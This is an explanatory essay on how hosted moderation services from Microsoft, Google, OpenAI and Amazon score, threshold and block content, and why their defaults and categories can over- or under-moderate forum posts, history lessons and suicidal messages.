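# How cloud moderation services shape what developers treat as safe

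## How a hosted moderation service turns a message into a decision

A hosted moderation service is a classifier that a vendor runs and that developers query over the internet to judge whether content is harmful. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Amazon offer one, as do smaller specialists. The customer is a downstream developer, the person or firm that builds an application on the service, such as a newspaper's comment section or the chat in a game. The application sends a text or an image and gets back numbers or labels for a set of harm categories, such as hate, violence or self-harm.

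Developers have good reasons to use a hosted service. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Moderation*, their audit of five commercial services, that human moderation is expensive, hard to scale, and exposes moderators to material that harms their mental health. A small forum has neither the data nor the staff to train its own classifier. Calling a vendor's classifier takes a few lines of code, and OpenAI's is free. But the forum also takes on the vendor's definition of harm, and often a suggested threshold for acting on it.

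### The path of one post

Suppose a member of a cycling forum writes that drivers who park in the bike lane just need to be slapped. Before publishing the post, the forum's software sends the text to a hosted service.

The developer controls this first step, choosing which posts to check and whether to check them before or after they appear. In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) found that Perspective API, a service that the Google unit Jigsaw launched in 2017 for comment sections and forums, scored each text separately and without context. Such a service gives a running joke between friends and a threat to a stranger the same score if the words are the same. OpenAI advised developers to split long posts into chunks for better accuracy, but as Hartmann and colleagues note, it did not explain what to do when one chunk is flagged and the next is not.

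The service then returns a score for each category, either a number or a level. The vendor decides which categories exist, what each one covers and which examples the model learns from. OpenAI's hate category covers only protected groups, so hateful content about chess players counts as harassment. Perspective's main measure was toxicity, which Jigsaw defined as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Rieder and Skop, at least ten crowd workers rated each training comment on a four-point scale. The model learned from these ratings, so they set the standard for every site that used the score.

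Moderation services return numbers that measure different things. OpenAI's scores run from 0 to 1 and express the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category. Perspective's gave the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment that way. Neither measures severity, meaning how harmful the content would be. A trivial insult can score 0.97 because it is clearly an insult, while a veiled death threat can score 0.40 because the wording is ambiguous. A developer who raises the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore flags only the clearest cases, which may not be the most harmful. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety returns a severity level instead. For violence in text, the scale runs from 0 to 7. Microsoft's example of level 3 is "Some people just need to be slapped", so the cyclist's post would probably receive that level too.

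The software flags or blocks content that scores at or above a threshold, which either the service or the developer can set. OpenAI returns a true-or-false flag alongside the raw scores and suggests starting with the flag for a first-pass decision. A developer who reads only the flag is using OpenAI's threshold, perhaps without having thought about it. Perspective returned only scores, so someone else had to choose the threshold, and it was not always the site. Coral, which makes commenting software for news publishers, offered a Perspective plugin with a default threshold of 0.8, which applied if the developer did not choose another, according to its *Toxic Comments* page.

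Unitary's *How to select thresholds* presents the company's default thresholds as the option that takes the least effort, but warns that the data they are based on may not resemble the customer's content.

In principle, the developer decides what happens to a flagged post. On a site with Coral's plugin, an author whose comment scored above 0.8 got a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scored too high, the software held it for a moderator, who saw the score and accepted or rejected the comment. A plugin for the forum software Discourse worked in much the same way. The gaming platform FACEIT used the same toxicity score to issue warnings or bans, with a human moderator for appeals, according to a press release from Jigsaw. Other sites might attach a warning label, restrict the post by age or country, or stop recommending it. A developer can also only log the flag. Some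 vendors now supply this last step too. Moderation API's *Thresholds* page describes one set of thresholds for flagging content and another for the action that follows, and the company says most teams begin with the defaults.

Several vendors advise against letting the software decide alone. Jigsaw discouraged fully automated moderation, OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, and Microsoft's *Transparency Note* recommends using the service to support human judgement. Coral promised that a person would always make the final decision. Human review is a limited safeguard, however. Hartmann and colleagues warn that moderators may simply follow the model's recommendation, and they expect that sites with few resources could set a score threshold and automatically delete anything above it.

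### Filters built into a language-model service

So far the service has only returned scores, and nothing happens to a post until the forum's own code acts on them. Some companies that sell access to language models also run a filter inside the model service that blocks content without any action by the developer's code.

Suppose the cycling forum adds an assistant that summarises long threads, using a model it rents from Microsoft. Each thread becomes part of a prompt, and classifiers check both the prompt and the model's answer. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the prompt reaches the threshold in any category, the request fails with an error and the forum gets no summary. If the answer reaches the threshold, the forum usually receives an empty response with a code giving the reason. With streaming, where text appears as the model produces it, the reader may already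 have seen several sentences before the filter cuts off the rest. If the filter breaks down, the request goes through unfiltered, and the response includes an error note that the developer has to look for.

Microsoft says its filter acts by default on content of medium severity and above, so a post at level 3, which falls in the low band, would pass. Customers can adjust the thresholds. For models, they can also choose a setting that labels content without blocking it, but only customers Microsoft has approved can turn off the detection of harmful content.

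OpenAI also lets developers ask for moderation scores in the same request that generates an answer, but the model answers as normal and the scores are returned with its answer. When the answer is streamed, the scores arrive only after the full text is ready. OpenAI therefore tells developers to review the results before showing the answer to anyone.

| Step | Service that only returns scores | Built-in filter |
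|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to check | Developer | Vendor, for prompts and answers alike |
| Defining the categories | Vendor, though some let customers add their own | Vendor |
| Setting the threshold | Developer, unless the application uses a ready-made flag or default | Vendor by default; developer within limits |
| Acting on the result | Developer | Vendor blocks by default; developer decides what the user sees next |

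A score-only service lets every post through unless the developer acts on the scores, whereas a built-in filter applies the vendor's settings in full unless the developer changes them.

### Two errors and one dial

Either kind of service can over-moderate, flagging acceptable content (a false positive), or under-moderate, letting harmful content through (a false negative). For a given classifier, lowering the threshold catches more harmful posts but also flags more innocent ones. In Microsoft's example, developers might set a lower threshold than the default for a children's game and a higher one for an adult game.

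An example with invented numbers shows the size of the problem. A forum receives 100,000 posts, of which 1% are harmful. At its current threshold, the service misses 20% of the harmful posts and flags 5% of the acceptable ones. It therefore catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful posts but also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 acceptable ones, so only about 14% of its 5,750 flags are correct. The table adds a lower and a higher threshold, also with invented error rates.

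| Threshold | Harmful posts missed | Acceptable posts flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 5% | 15% | 950 | 14,850 | 6% |
| Current | 20% | 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| Higher | 50% | 1% | 500 | 990 | 34% |

The right threshold depends on what happens to a flagged post. If a flag only sends the post to a moderator, who needs thirty seconds to clear it, the current setting creates about 48 hours of work, which the forum may find acceptable for catching 800 harmful posts. If a flag deletes the post, the same setting removes about six acceptable posts for every harmful one. A vendor choosing a default for all its customers cannot know which action each will take. Microsoft makes a similar point when it says that no single estimate of accuracy applies to every use of its service.

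### Why test results look better

The starting rates in that example are not outlandish. On one collection of online comments, Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective missed 20.9% of the hateful ones and flagged 3.3% of the rest. Yet a developer who reads test results of that sort would hardly guess that most flags on a live forum could be wrong. Much of the gap comes from how common harmful content is in the test. Write p for the share of posts that are harmful, c for the share of harmful posts the service catches, and w for the share of acceptable posts it wrongly flags. Then

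share of flags that are right = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × w).

If 1% of posts are harmful, and the service catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable posts, 14% of its flags are right. On a test set of 100,000 posts, half of them harmful, the same service catches 40,000 harmful posts and wrongly flags 2,500 acceptable ones, so 94% of its flags are right. The classifier has not improved, but the test set has far fewer acceptable posts for it to get wrong.

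All four test sets in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues were half hateful. Balancing a test set this way is sound because it gives enough hateful examples to compare services, and the two error rates do not depend on the mix, although the share of flags that are correct does. Hateful posts are much rarer in real traffic. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, put them at 0.16% of all posts, against 31% in English-language hate speech datasets, and cites this difference to explain why performance falls outside the laboratory.

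*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest measurement of this drop. The team drew random samples of 20,000 tweets, all from one day in September 2022, for each of eight languages and four countries. Three people labeled every tweet, and on average 0.7% were hateful. The team then ran Perspective and a range of openly available models on the samples. Their average precision, which is roughly the share of flags that are right, averaged over the possible thresholds, was 9.4%. The same models reached 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a suite of purpose-written test sentences. Perspective scored higher than most of the other models, but its average precision on the English tweets was only 10.1%.

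Rarity explains only part of this drop, because the classifiers also confused hate with ordinary rudeness. Nearly a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive without being hateful. Some samples contained few hateful tweets (only 31 for Kenya), so the individual figures are rough, but the drop is much too large for that to explain it. Human review can make up for weak classifiers, but Tonneau and colleagues estimate that, even with the best available model, moderators would have to read at least a tenth of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hate. For English, that meant 5.1 million tweets a day.

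A developer could learn all this by testing the service on a sample of its own posts, and could then move the threshold or change what a flag does, but many developers may never do so. Suppose the cycling forum keeps the default settings and the slapping post disappears. Nobody at the forum decided that the remark was violent, or how violent a remark has to be, and the vendor has never heard of the forum. Views differ on whose judgement the final decision is when a developer accepts the vendor's categories and settings unchanged. One view is that this is a good arrangement, because the vendor's specialists know more about harmful content than a cycling club does. Another is that the same judgement, including its mistakes, now applies to every site that made the same choice. A third is that the forum remains in charge, since it picked the service and can change the settings or leave.

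## What the main vendors count as harmful and what they block by default

Default moderation differs by vendor. Microsoft's hosted language models filter four kinds of harmful content by default, while the comparable filters in Google's current Gemini models are off. OpenAI's moderation service scores content and leaves developers to decide what to do with it. Amazon's content filters are inactive until a developer sets one up.

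### What applies if the developer changes nothing

By default, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service blocks hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm rated medium severity or higher on every model except Whisper, which transcribes speech. The service also checks prompts for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and answers for copyrighted text and code. Models that generate images get further checks, including for profanity, public figures and deceptive pictures of political candidates.

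Microsoft trained and tested the four main text classifiers in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. The same medium threshold applies to a Polish forum, but developers have less reason to trust it there because Polish is not one of those languages.

The defaults vary even within Microsoft. *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, written for the older version of Microsoft's developer portal, gives a low threshold for image models, whereas the Azure OpenAI list gives a medium threshold for image generation. In the older version, the filter runs only if the developer calls the model through Microsoft's Model Inference API, so a developer using another interface could easily believe the filter was on when it wasn't.

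Google's adjustable filters for the Gemini API cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks. According to Google's *Safety settings*, these filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because Google considers the models safe enough by themselves for most uses. Google's judgement about what is harmful has therefore moved from filters with documented thresholds into the model's training, where developers have no threshold to look up.

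Developers cannot turn off some of Google's protections. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists several of these, including protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and a filter on answers that might expose sensitive personal data such as bank account numbers. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the guide to the business version, also gives "off" as the default for recent models, although a sample request on the same page still labels medium as the default.

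OpenAI's moderation endpoint, where developers send content to be checked, has 13 categories. Six are broad: harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other seven each cover a narrower part of one of these, such as threatening harassment or sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own score and flag.

Only six of the 13 categories work on images: the three for self-harm, the two for violence, and sexual content. If a developer sends an image without text, the other seven return a score of 0. A racist cartoon therefore scores 0 for hate, which looks like a clean result even though the image was never checked for hate. Sexual content involving minors is also a text-only category. OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected child abuse images to this endpoint and offers approved organisations a separate classifier for them.

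Amazon rents out models from many companies through its Bedrock service and packages its filters in configurable sets called guardrails. Amazon's documentation page *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* defines five harm categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct. Misconduct covers crime, fraud and taking advantage of people. There is no category for self-harm. Another filter checks for attacks on the model itself.

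By default, Amazon applies none of this. A developer must create a guardrail with at least one filter, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*, and then name it when calling a model, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Developers who create one in Amazon's web console can accept preset settings. Turbot, which sells tools for managing cloud accounts, lists these in *Control* as medium strength for all five harm categories, in both prompts and answers.

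A Bedrock application without a guardrail still has some protection. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for apparent child sexual abuse material in images, which can block a request and lead to a report to the authorities. Amazon's Nova models also have built-in moderation. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) lists child protection and privacy among the controls customers cannot change.

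Amazon sells a separate service for pictures and video, Rekognition, which returns labels but blocks nothing. By default it returns any label with a confidence of at least 50%, according to AWS's *ModerationLabel*. AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* lists ten top-level groups that extend well beyond harm in the usual sense, including alcohol, gambling, rude gestures and swimwear as well as violence and hate symbols. Rekognition also labels a kiss on the lips, and it classes a woman's bare nipple as explicit nudity but a man's as non-explicit. Self-harm, which is missing from Bedrock's list, falls under graphic violence.

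| Service | Harm categories | If the developer sets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI text models | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm | Blocks medium severity and above in prompts and answers |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 and later | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous content | Adjustable filters off; child safety and other core protections on |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 13 categories in six families | Returns flags and scores; blocks nothing |
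| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct | No filter until the developer creates and calls a guardrail |
| Amazon Rekognition | Ten groups, from explicit nudity to gambling | Returns labels at 50% confidence or more; blocks nothing |

### What "medium" measures

A developer who switches between Microsoft's service and the Gemini API and keeps the "medium" setting changes the policy, because Microsoft's medium is a level of severity and the Gemini API's is a level of probability. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second sentence more severe.

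Suppose, for illustration, that the punching sentence rates medium for probability and low for severity, while the slashing sentence rates low for probability and medium for severity. Each vendor's medium setting would then give a different result.

| Filter set to medium | "The robot punched me" | "The robot slashed me up" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API (probability) | Blocked | Allowed |
| Amazon Bedrock (confidence) | Blocked | Allowed |
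| Microsoft (severity) | Allowed | Blocked |
| Google Cloud's default method (either one) | Blocked | Blocked |

The table applies only if both sentences fall within a category the vendor checks, which is doubtful. Google has no adjustable category for violence as such, and Amazon's covers only threats and glorification.

The last row follows Google Cloud's description of its thresholds. When a developer configures the filter in code, the medium setting blocks content if either the probability or the severity reaches medium. In Google Cloud's web console, the filter uses probability alone, so the same setting can block different content depending on where the developer chooses it.

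One of Google Cloud's own code samples shows an answer being blocked at the filter's strictest setting. The model's instructions are to be as mean as possible and to list five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter blocks the answer as harassment, with a probability score of 0.72 and a severity score of 0.31. Both scores count as medium, so the medium setting would have blocked it too. Google Cloud defines harassment as abuse that targets another individual, but the remarks requested here are aimed at the universe.

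The names of the settings can also mislead developers. A low threshold is the strictest setting at Microsoft, because it blocks everything from low severity upwards, but low is the loosest active setting at Amazon, where the levels describe filter strength. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a low-strength filter blocks only what the classifier is highly confident is harmful. Someone who assumes the names mean the same thing at both vendors will loosen a filter while trying to tighten it. Microsoft's guide to guardrails contains the same mistake, labelling the low setting "least restrictive" and the high setting "most restrictive", although its descriptions of what each one flags imply the reverse.

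### Teaching history under Microsoft's definitions

Microsoft publishes descriptions and examples for each level of its severity scale. For violence, the safe level includes violent terms used in generic and safe contexts such as education, media, medicine and history. The medium level, which the default setting blocks, includes "Historical references to genocide and the Holocaust without endorsement or glorification", so a textbook paragraph about Auschwitz fits both descriptions.

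Reserving the medium level for graphic accounts might reconcile them, since that level opens with graphic depictions of violence and death, but the definitions for images suggest otherwise. They place death in historical, educational or funerary settings at low severity, but genocide and mass killings in historical and educational settings at medium. History is generally acceptable under these definitions, but genocide looks like a deliberate exception.

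If the text filter works the same way, a history-teaching application on the default setting could return an error message when a pupil asks how the Nazis organised the deportations to Treblinka. Even if the question passed, the filter could block the model's reply. The medium level also lists neutral references to terrorist groups and to known mass shootings, so lessons on recent history could be blocked too. The high level includes content that references forced labour, which, read literally, covers a lesson on plantation slavery.

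Microsoft also lists Holocaust denial at medium severity, in the hate category. So on a literal reading, the default blocks both the denial and the lesson that would correct it.

The developer could raise the violence threshold to high, which would let the Treblinka question through. But it would also let through Microsoft's example of medium violence, which is advice to travel to another city and shoot a stranger with a silenced gun to avoid getting caught. The school needs a filter that distinguishes describing violence from encouraging it, and the medium level includes both.

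The other vendors' definitions give different results. OpenAI's violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or injury, with no exception for history or fiction. In its guide, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8. OpenAI's endpoint could well flag a Holocaust lesson, but it would not block it. Amazon's violence category covers glorification and threats, so the lesson falls outside it. Google's example of content with low probability and high severity is a medical or historical discussion that mentions violence. Such a discussion passes the Gemini API's filters when they are switched on and set to medium. Google Cloud's either-or rule blocks it for high severity alone, even at the loosest active setting.

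These conclusions come from reading the definitions, not from testing the classifiers. A classifier learns from examples and can be stricter or looser than its written rules, so Microsoft's may rate a sober account of the Wannsee Conference as safe every time. The developer can check in an afternoon by running a few chapters of the textbook through it.

### A suicidal message on a support forum

Suppose a member of a bereavement forum writes that they keep wishing they were dead, don't know how to get through the week, and would like to hear from anyone who has felt the same. The forum's operators want the post to stay up and a volunteer to answer it quickly. They also run an assistant, built on a rented model, that reads new posts and suggests helplines. As with the history lesson, the analysis below applies the vendors' written rules, and the classifiers might behave differently.

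Microsoft's definitions put the post on the boundary between low severity, which the default allows, and medium, which it blocks. The low level for self-harm includes personal experiences and seeking professional help. Its example is similar to this post, with someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide asking for advice. The medium level includes "Fantasies, desire, wishes or personal experiences about self-harm/suicide". Both levels include personal experiences, but only medium includes wishes. If the classifier follows the wording, the wish to be dead makes the post medium, so the assistant's request fails with an error and the member doesn't get the list of helplines.

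A cautious developer who chose Microsoft's strictest setting for a forum for vulnerable people would make matters worse, because the filter would then also block low-level content, including posts from people who say they are seeking help. Similarly, the low level of the hate category includes content that protects identity groups or describes them positively, so a strict setting for a children's application could block a pupil who speaks up for a minority.

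With Google's current models, the adjustable filters are off by default, so the post reaches the model. None of the fixed protections mentions suicide. If the forum turned on the filter for dangerous content, the post should still pass, because that category covers text that promotes, encourages or gives instructions for self-harm, and the member does none of these. But the filter scores how likely text is to be harmful, so it could wrongly give a high score to a message full of words about death.

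OpenAI's self-harm intent category, which covers speakers who say they are harming themselves or intend to, comes close to what the forum needs. A clear statement of intent belongs there, but the definition leaves some doubt about this post because a wish to be dead stops short of a plan. The forum could send every flag in this category straight to a volunteer and leave the post visible. It would need to handle the assistant's own replies with care, since OpenAI warns that a refusal or another safety-aware answer can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. A message offering a suicide helpline might trigger one.

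No category in Amazon's guardrail clearly covers the post. The violence category covers threats to injure a person, but stretching it to include a threat to hurt oneself is a stretch. The post would most likely pass unnoticed, though the model could still refuse to respond. AWS's customer guide, *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, lists healthcare providers who process crisis intervention notes among the legitimate users who might encounter refusals. It attributes these refusals to the models' own training, their makers' policies and Amazon's abuse detection.

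Now suppose another member replies by telling the first that they are worthless and should kill themselves. Every vendor's rules cover this reply, but some don't distinguish it from the post it answers.

| Vendor | The member's wish to be dead | The reply telling them to kill themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Self-harm, low or medium | Self-harm, medium |
| Google, with filters on | Outside the definitions | Harassment; dangerous content |
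| OpenAI | Possibly self-harm intent | Harassment; self-harm; self-harm instructions |
| Amazon Bedrock, with a guardrail | No clear category | Insults |

Microsoft's example of medium self-harm is almost word for word the second message. A forum that receives only "self-harm, medium" cannot tell whether the message came from a person in danger, for whom it would want to call someone, or from the bully, whom it would want to ban. OpenAI's narrower categories let a developer tell the two apart, but only if the developer reads them instead of relying on the overall flag, which would be true for the bully's reply and quite possibly for the member's post as well.

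### How well OpenAI's classifier ranks each category

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a performance figure for each of the 13 categories, which matters because even a well-defined category is of little use if the classifier recognises it poorly. The document is dated June 2026, but the tests date from the model's release in September 2024 and used the datasets available then. They cover only text, although the model also accepts images for six of the categories.

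The metric is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is closely related to the average precision that Tonneau and colleagues measured on tweets. The curve plots precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful, against recall, the share of harmful posts that are flagged, at every possible threshold. The area is 1 if every harmful post scores higher than every acceptable one.

For example, if five posts are sorted by score, the two harmful ones might come first and fourth. To catch the first, the service has to flag one post, so its precision is 1 out of 1. To catch both, it has to flag four, so its precision is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. The average of 1 and 0.5 is 0.75. If the harmful posts had come first and second, the average would have been 1.

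| Broad category | Figure | Narrower category | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | Involving minors | 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent | 0.826 |
| | | Instructions | 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening | 0.711 |
| Illicit | 0.747 | Violent | 0.725 |

In all six families the narrower categories score worse than the broad one. The classifier may be weakest on threats and on instructions for self-harm, which are among the most dangerous things people post, but rarity alone could produce the same pattern. A classifier that scored posts at random would get a figure roughly equal to the share of harmful posts in the test, so about 0.02 if 2% were harmful and 0.5 if half were. Threatening harassment is a subset of harassment and therefore presumably rarer in the test data. OpenAI doesn't give the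 shares, so outsiders can't tell from these figures how much of the gap between 0.950 and 0.637 reflects the difficulty of the category.

Figures are likely to be lower on a live forum, where harmful posts are rare, as the tests on random tweets suggest. The published figures also don't show how often the flag is wrong, because the area under the curve summarizes every possible threshold, including many that no one would use, while the flag depends on one. The intent category's score of 0.826 means that it ranks posts fairly well, but the bereavement forum's operators can't tell from that score how many suicidal members the flag would miss.

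OpenAI also acknowledges a bias that a score for a whole category would not reveal. A model that has seen many hateful sentences about a group may come to treat the group's name as a sign of hate. To counter this, OpenAI wrote template sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it safe. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised an earlier model's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI says the bias was reduced to some degree, so a forum where people discuss their own ethnicity or religion has reason to check for posts that were wrongly flagged.

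### The vendors' lists beside the MLCommons hazards

Each vendor wrote its own list of harms, and comparing a list with one from elsewhere makes its omissions easier to see. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, uses twelve hazard categories in AILuminate, its safety test for general-purpose chat models. Amazon treats the twelve as a reasonable starting point and uses them as the sample policy in AWS's *Content moderation*, a guide to moderating text with its Nova models.

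MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that the benchmark sends prompts to a chat model and judges the replies. The vendors' categories also apply to what users write, so the comparison is inexact. The table shows where each hazard would fall under the vendors' written definitions, whether or not the filter is on by default.

| MLCommons hazard | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock |
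|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Hate | Hate speech | Hate | Hate |
| Sexual content | Sexual | Sexually explicit | Sexual | Sexual |
| Violent crimes | Violence | Dangerous content | Illicit/violent; violence | Violence; misconduct |
| Sex-related crimes | Sexual | Partly, in two categories | Partly, under sexual and illicit | Partly, under sexual and misconduct |
| Child sexual exploitation | Sexual | Always blocked | Own category, text only | Separate check on images |
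| Weapons of mass destruction | Partly, under violence | Always-on protection | Partly, under illicit/violent | Partly, under misconduct |
| Suicide and self-harm | Self-harm | Within dangerous content | Three categories | None |
| Nonviolent crimes | Almost none | Within dangerous content | Illicit | Misconduct |
| Privacy | Optional filter, in preview | Always on, for answers | None | Optional filter |
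| Intellectual property | Protected text and code | Check for recited sources | None | None |
| Defamation | None | None | None | None |
| Specialised advice without a disclaimer | None | None, apart from elections in some models | None | None built in |

All four vendors cover hate, sexual content and violent crime, but their lists have different gaps. Microsoft's four categories don't cover fraud, theft or drugs, so a question about how to shoplift, which is OpenAI's example of illicit content, fits none of them. Amazon's guardrail covers that question but has no category for suicide. A developer who treats any one of these lists as complete will miss a harm that another vendor gives its own category.

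No vendor has a category for defamation, presumably because a classifier that sees only the text cannot check the facts. MLCommons counts a statement as defamatory only if it is verifiably false and likely to injure someone's reputation. A politely worded claim that a named dentist has lost her licence would pass every filter, whether it is true or invented. Specialised advice is also missing. MLCommons objects to medical, legal, financial or electoral advice that comes without a disclaimer, but vendors may have left this category out because many applications exist to give such advice. Amazon leaves this to developers, who can define forbidden topics, and gives the example of a banking assistant that avoids illegal investment advice.

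All four vendors also check for ordinary insults, which MLCommons does not count as hazards in themselves because its hate category covers only protected characteristics. Their names for this category are insults, harassment or, in Microsoft's case, hate. Microsoft's example of low-severity hate is "I hate you! You are so stupid."

The larger difference is in each list's test for harm. MLCommons counts a text as harmful if it enables, encourages or endorses a violent crime or self-harm. By that standard, the Holocaust lesson and the bereaved member's post are acceptable, but the bully's reply is not. Microsoft and OpenAI also count depictions of violence, and Microsoft counts expressing a wish to die.

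## The case for relying on shared services

A vendor's list of harms can be better than anything a small developer could build, even if it has gaps. A good classifier needs rare examples, trained annotators, many languages and constant upkeep, because slurs and coded insults keep changing. Most of these costs stay the same whether one site uses the classifier or a million do. A vendor can spread them over all its customers, but the cycling forum would have to pay them alone.

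Moderation technology can be expensive. YouTube spent over $100 million on its technology for finding copyright violations, according to *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020). Small companies may also not expect to need moderation. Discord, a chat platform for gamers, found white supremacist groups using it.

### What a small developer would use instead

The simplest home-made filter is a list of banned words. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020) describe its weaknesses in *Algorithmic content moderation*. Users work out which words are banned and misspell them, someone has to keep the list up to date, and a crude list blocks "association" because it starts with "ass". A list also can't tell a threat from a warning about threats. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its classifier and includes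 some of the training sentences. A list containing "kill" would miss one of them, "I want to klll all immigrants", but would block another, "Threatening to kill all immigrants will get you thrown in jail."

JustPaste.it, a content-sharing site run by one young Polish man, Mariusz Żurawek, became popular with people spreading Islamic State propaganda. Żurawek struggled to moderate posts in Arabic, and one option was to remove Arabic from the site. Joining an industry database of known terrorist material gave him a way to find the propaganda without doing that. Douek uses the case to argue that sharing tools can protect speech. The wider argument assumes that many small developers are in a similar position, which is plausible, but one case can't establish it.

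### How OpenAI built its classifier

Harmful text is so rare that just finding it takes a lot of work. Markov and colleagues found hateful threats in 0.03% of a random sample of the text passing through OpenAI's services. At that rate, someone would have to read about 3.3 million texts to collect 1,000 hateful threats, which would take nearly 28 years of full-time work at one minute per text.

The team first divided harmful text into five broad categories and listed what did not count, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted to comment on it. Vague instructions led annotators to rely on their own judgement and label inconsistently, so the team held regular sessions on borderline cases and then tightened the instructions.

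A classifier needs some examples before it can help find more. Public datasets had little on self-harm or graphic violence, so the team used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write examples. In one prompt, the team asked for a forum post by a teenage girl about a friend who had cut herself the week before, with some writing errors and the word "camera". Random details like the camera kept the texts varied.

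The next stage was active learning, in which the current model helps choose the texts that people label next:

1. Draw a large random sample of real traffic, mask personal information, and score every text with the latest model.
2. Select some texts at random, some that score above a threshold for a harm category, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model is least certain.
3. Have people label the selection, retrain the model on it, and start again.

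The team tested this method in three rounds, each time scoring 500,000 texts and picking about 2,000 to label. About 40% of the texts picked this way were harmful, compared with 3.4% of those picked at random. For hateful threats, the share rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, which would cut those 28 years to a little over one. But the method needs a large stream of text to pick from, which a small forum doesn't have.

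Even careful annotators make mistakes. The usual check, measuring how often annotators and auditors agree, reveals little about these mistakes because nearly all text is harmless and the two groups agree on almost everything. The team instead audited small samples from each category. Half of each sample was text that annotators had labelled harmful, and half was text that the model had rated as probably harmful. The team also split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. Where a model's score disagreed with the label, auditors checked a sample of the disputed texts. If more than 30% of the labels in that sample were wrong, annotators relabelled all the disputed texts.

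Testers then looked for features that the model wrongly treated as signs of harmful content. One version of the model gave high hate scores to text containing a # sign, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. Words such as "black" also raised the score, even in a sentence about cats. The team added its 69,000 template sentences to counter such errors.

Markov and colleagues used the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, to measure how much each kind of data helped. The test texts came from OpenAI's traffic.

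| Training data | Hate | Harassment | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.258 | 0.490 | 0.063 |
| Plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.326 | 0.532 | 0.086 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled examples of real traffic | 0.843 | 0.453 | 0.640 | 0.621 |

The curated examples helped with hate but barely with self-harm, and the figure for graphic violence, a subcategory, fell from 0.165 to 0.093. The real traffic helped much more. Performance got worse when the team added unchecked synthetic examples amounting to twice the labelled training set.

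The team also tried to do without labels. It used 100,000 unlabelled texts from real traffic to train the model to represent public text and OpenAI's traffic in similar ways, so that what it learned from one would apply to the other. When the model had only public labels, this raised the self-harm figure from 0.063 to 0.281. When it also had labelled traffic, the gain almost disappeared, and the figure for hate fell slightly.

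These results partly support the economic argument. Labelling 60,000 texts at a minute each takes 1,000 hours, which is a small expense for OpenAI and a very large one for a volunteer-run forum. But the examples that helped most came from the same stream of traffic as the test data, and that traffic consisted largely of long prompts to a language model, which are unlike forum comments. If a classifier does best on the kind of text it was trained on, the forum has good reason to want its own posts in the training data, and the big services may not allow that. *Digital Guardians* (2025), which tested moderation tools on comments from German online newspapers, notes that users can retrain neither OpenAI's moderation model nor Perspective's.

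OpenAI's comparison with Perspective also shows how much the fit between training and use matters. OpenAI's classifier scored higher on two outside collections of hate speech that it had not been trained on, by 0.647 to 0.596 on one and 0.905 to 0.875 on the other. Perspective was better at finding toxic comments in Jigsaw's own collection, by 0.977 to 0.930, although OpenAI had no category that matched toxicity exactly.

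A small developer would probably find it hardest to compete on language coverage. In 2022 only about 5% of the training examples for OpenAI's moderation classifier were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested it in those languages. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes a replacement built on GPT-4o, a much more capable language model. On an internal test of 40 languages, the new classifier scored 42% higher than the old one and improved in 98% of the languages. In nine of them, including Polish, Vietnamese and Indonesian, it did better than the old classifier had done in English. Polish is not among the eight languages that Microsoft tested, but a Polish forum using OpenAI's service got this improvement free of charge.

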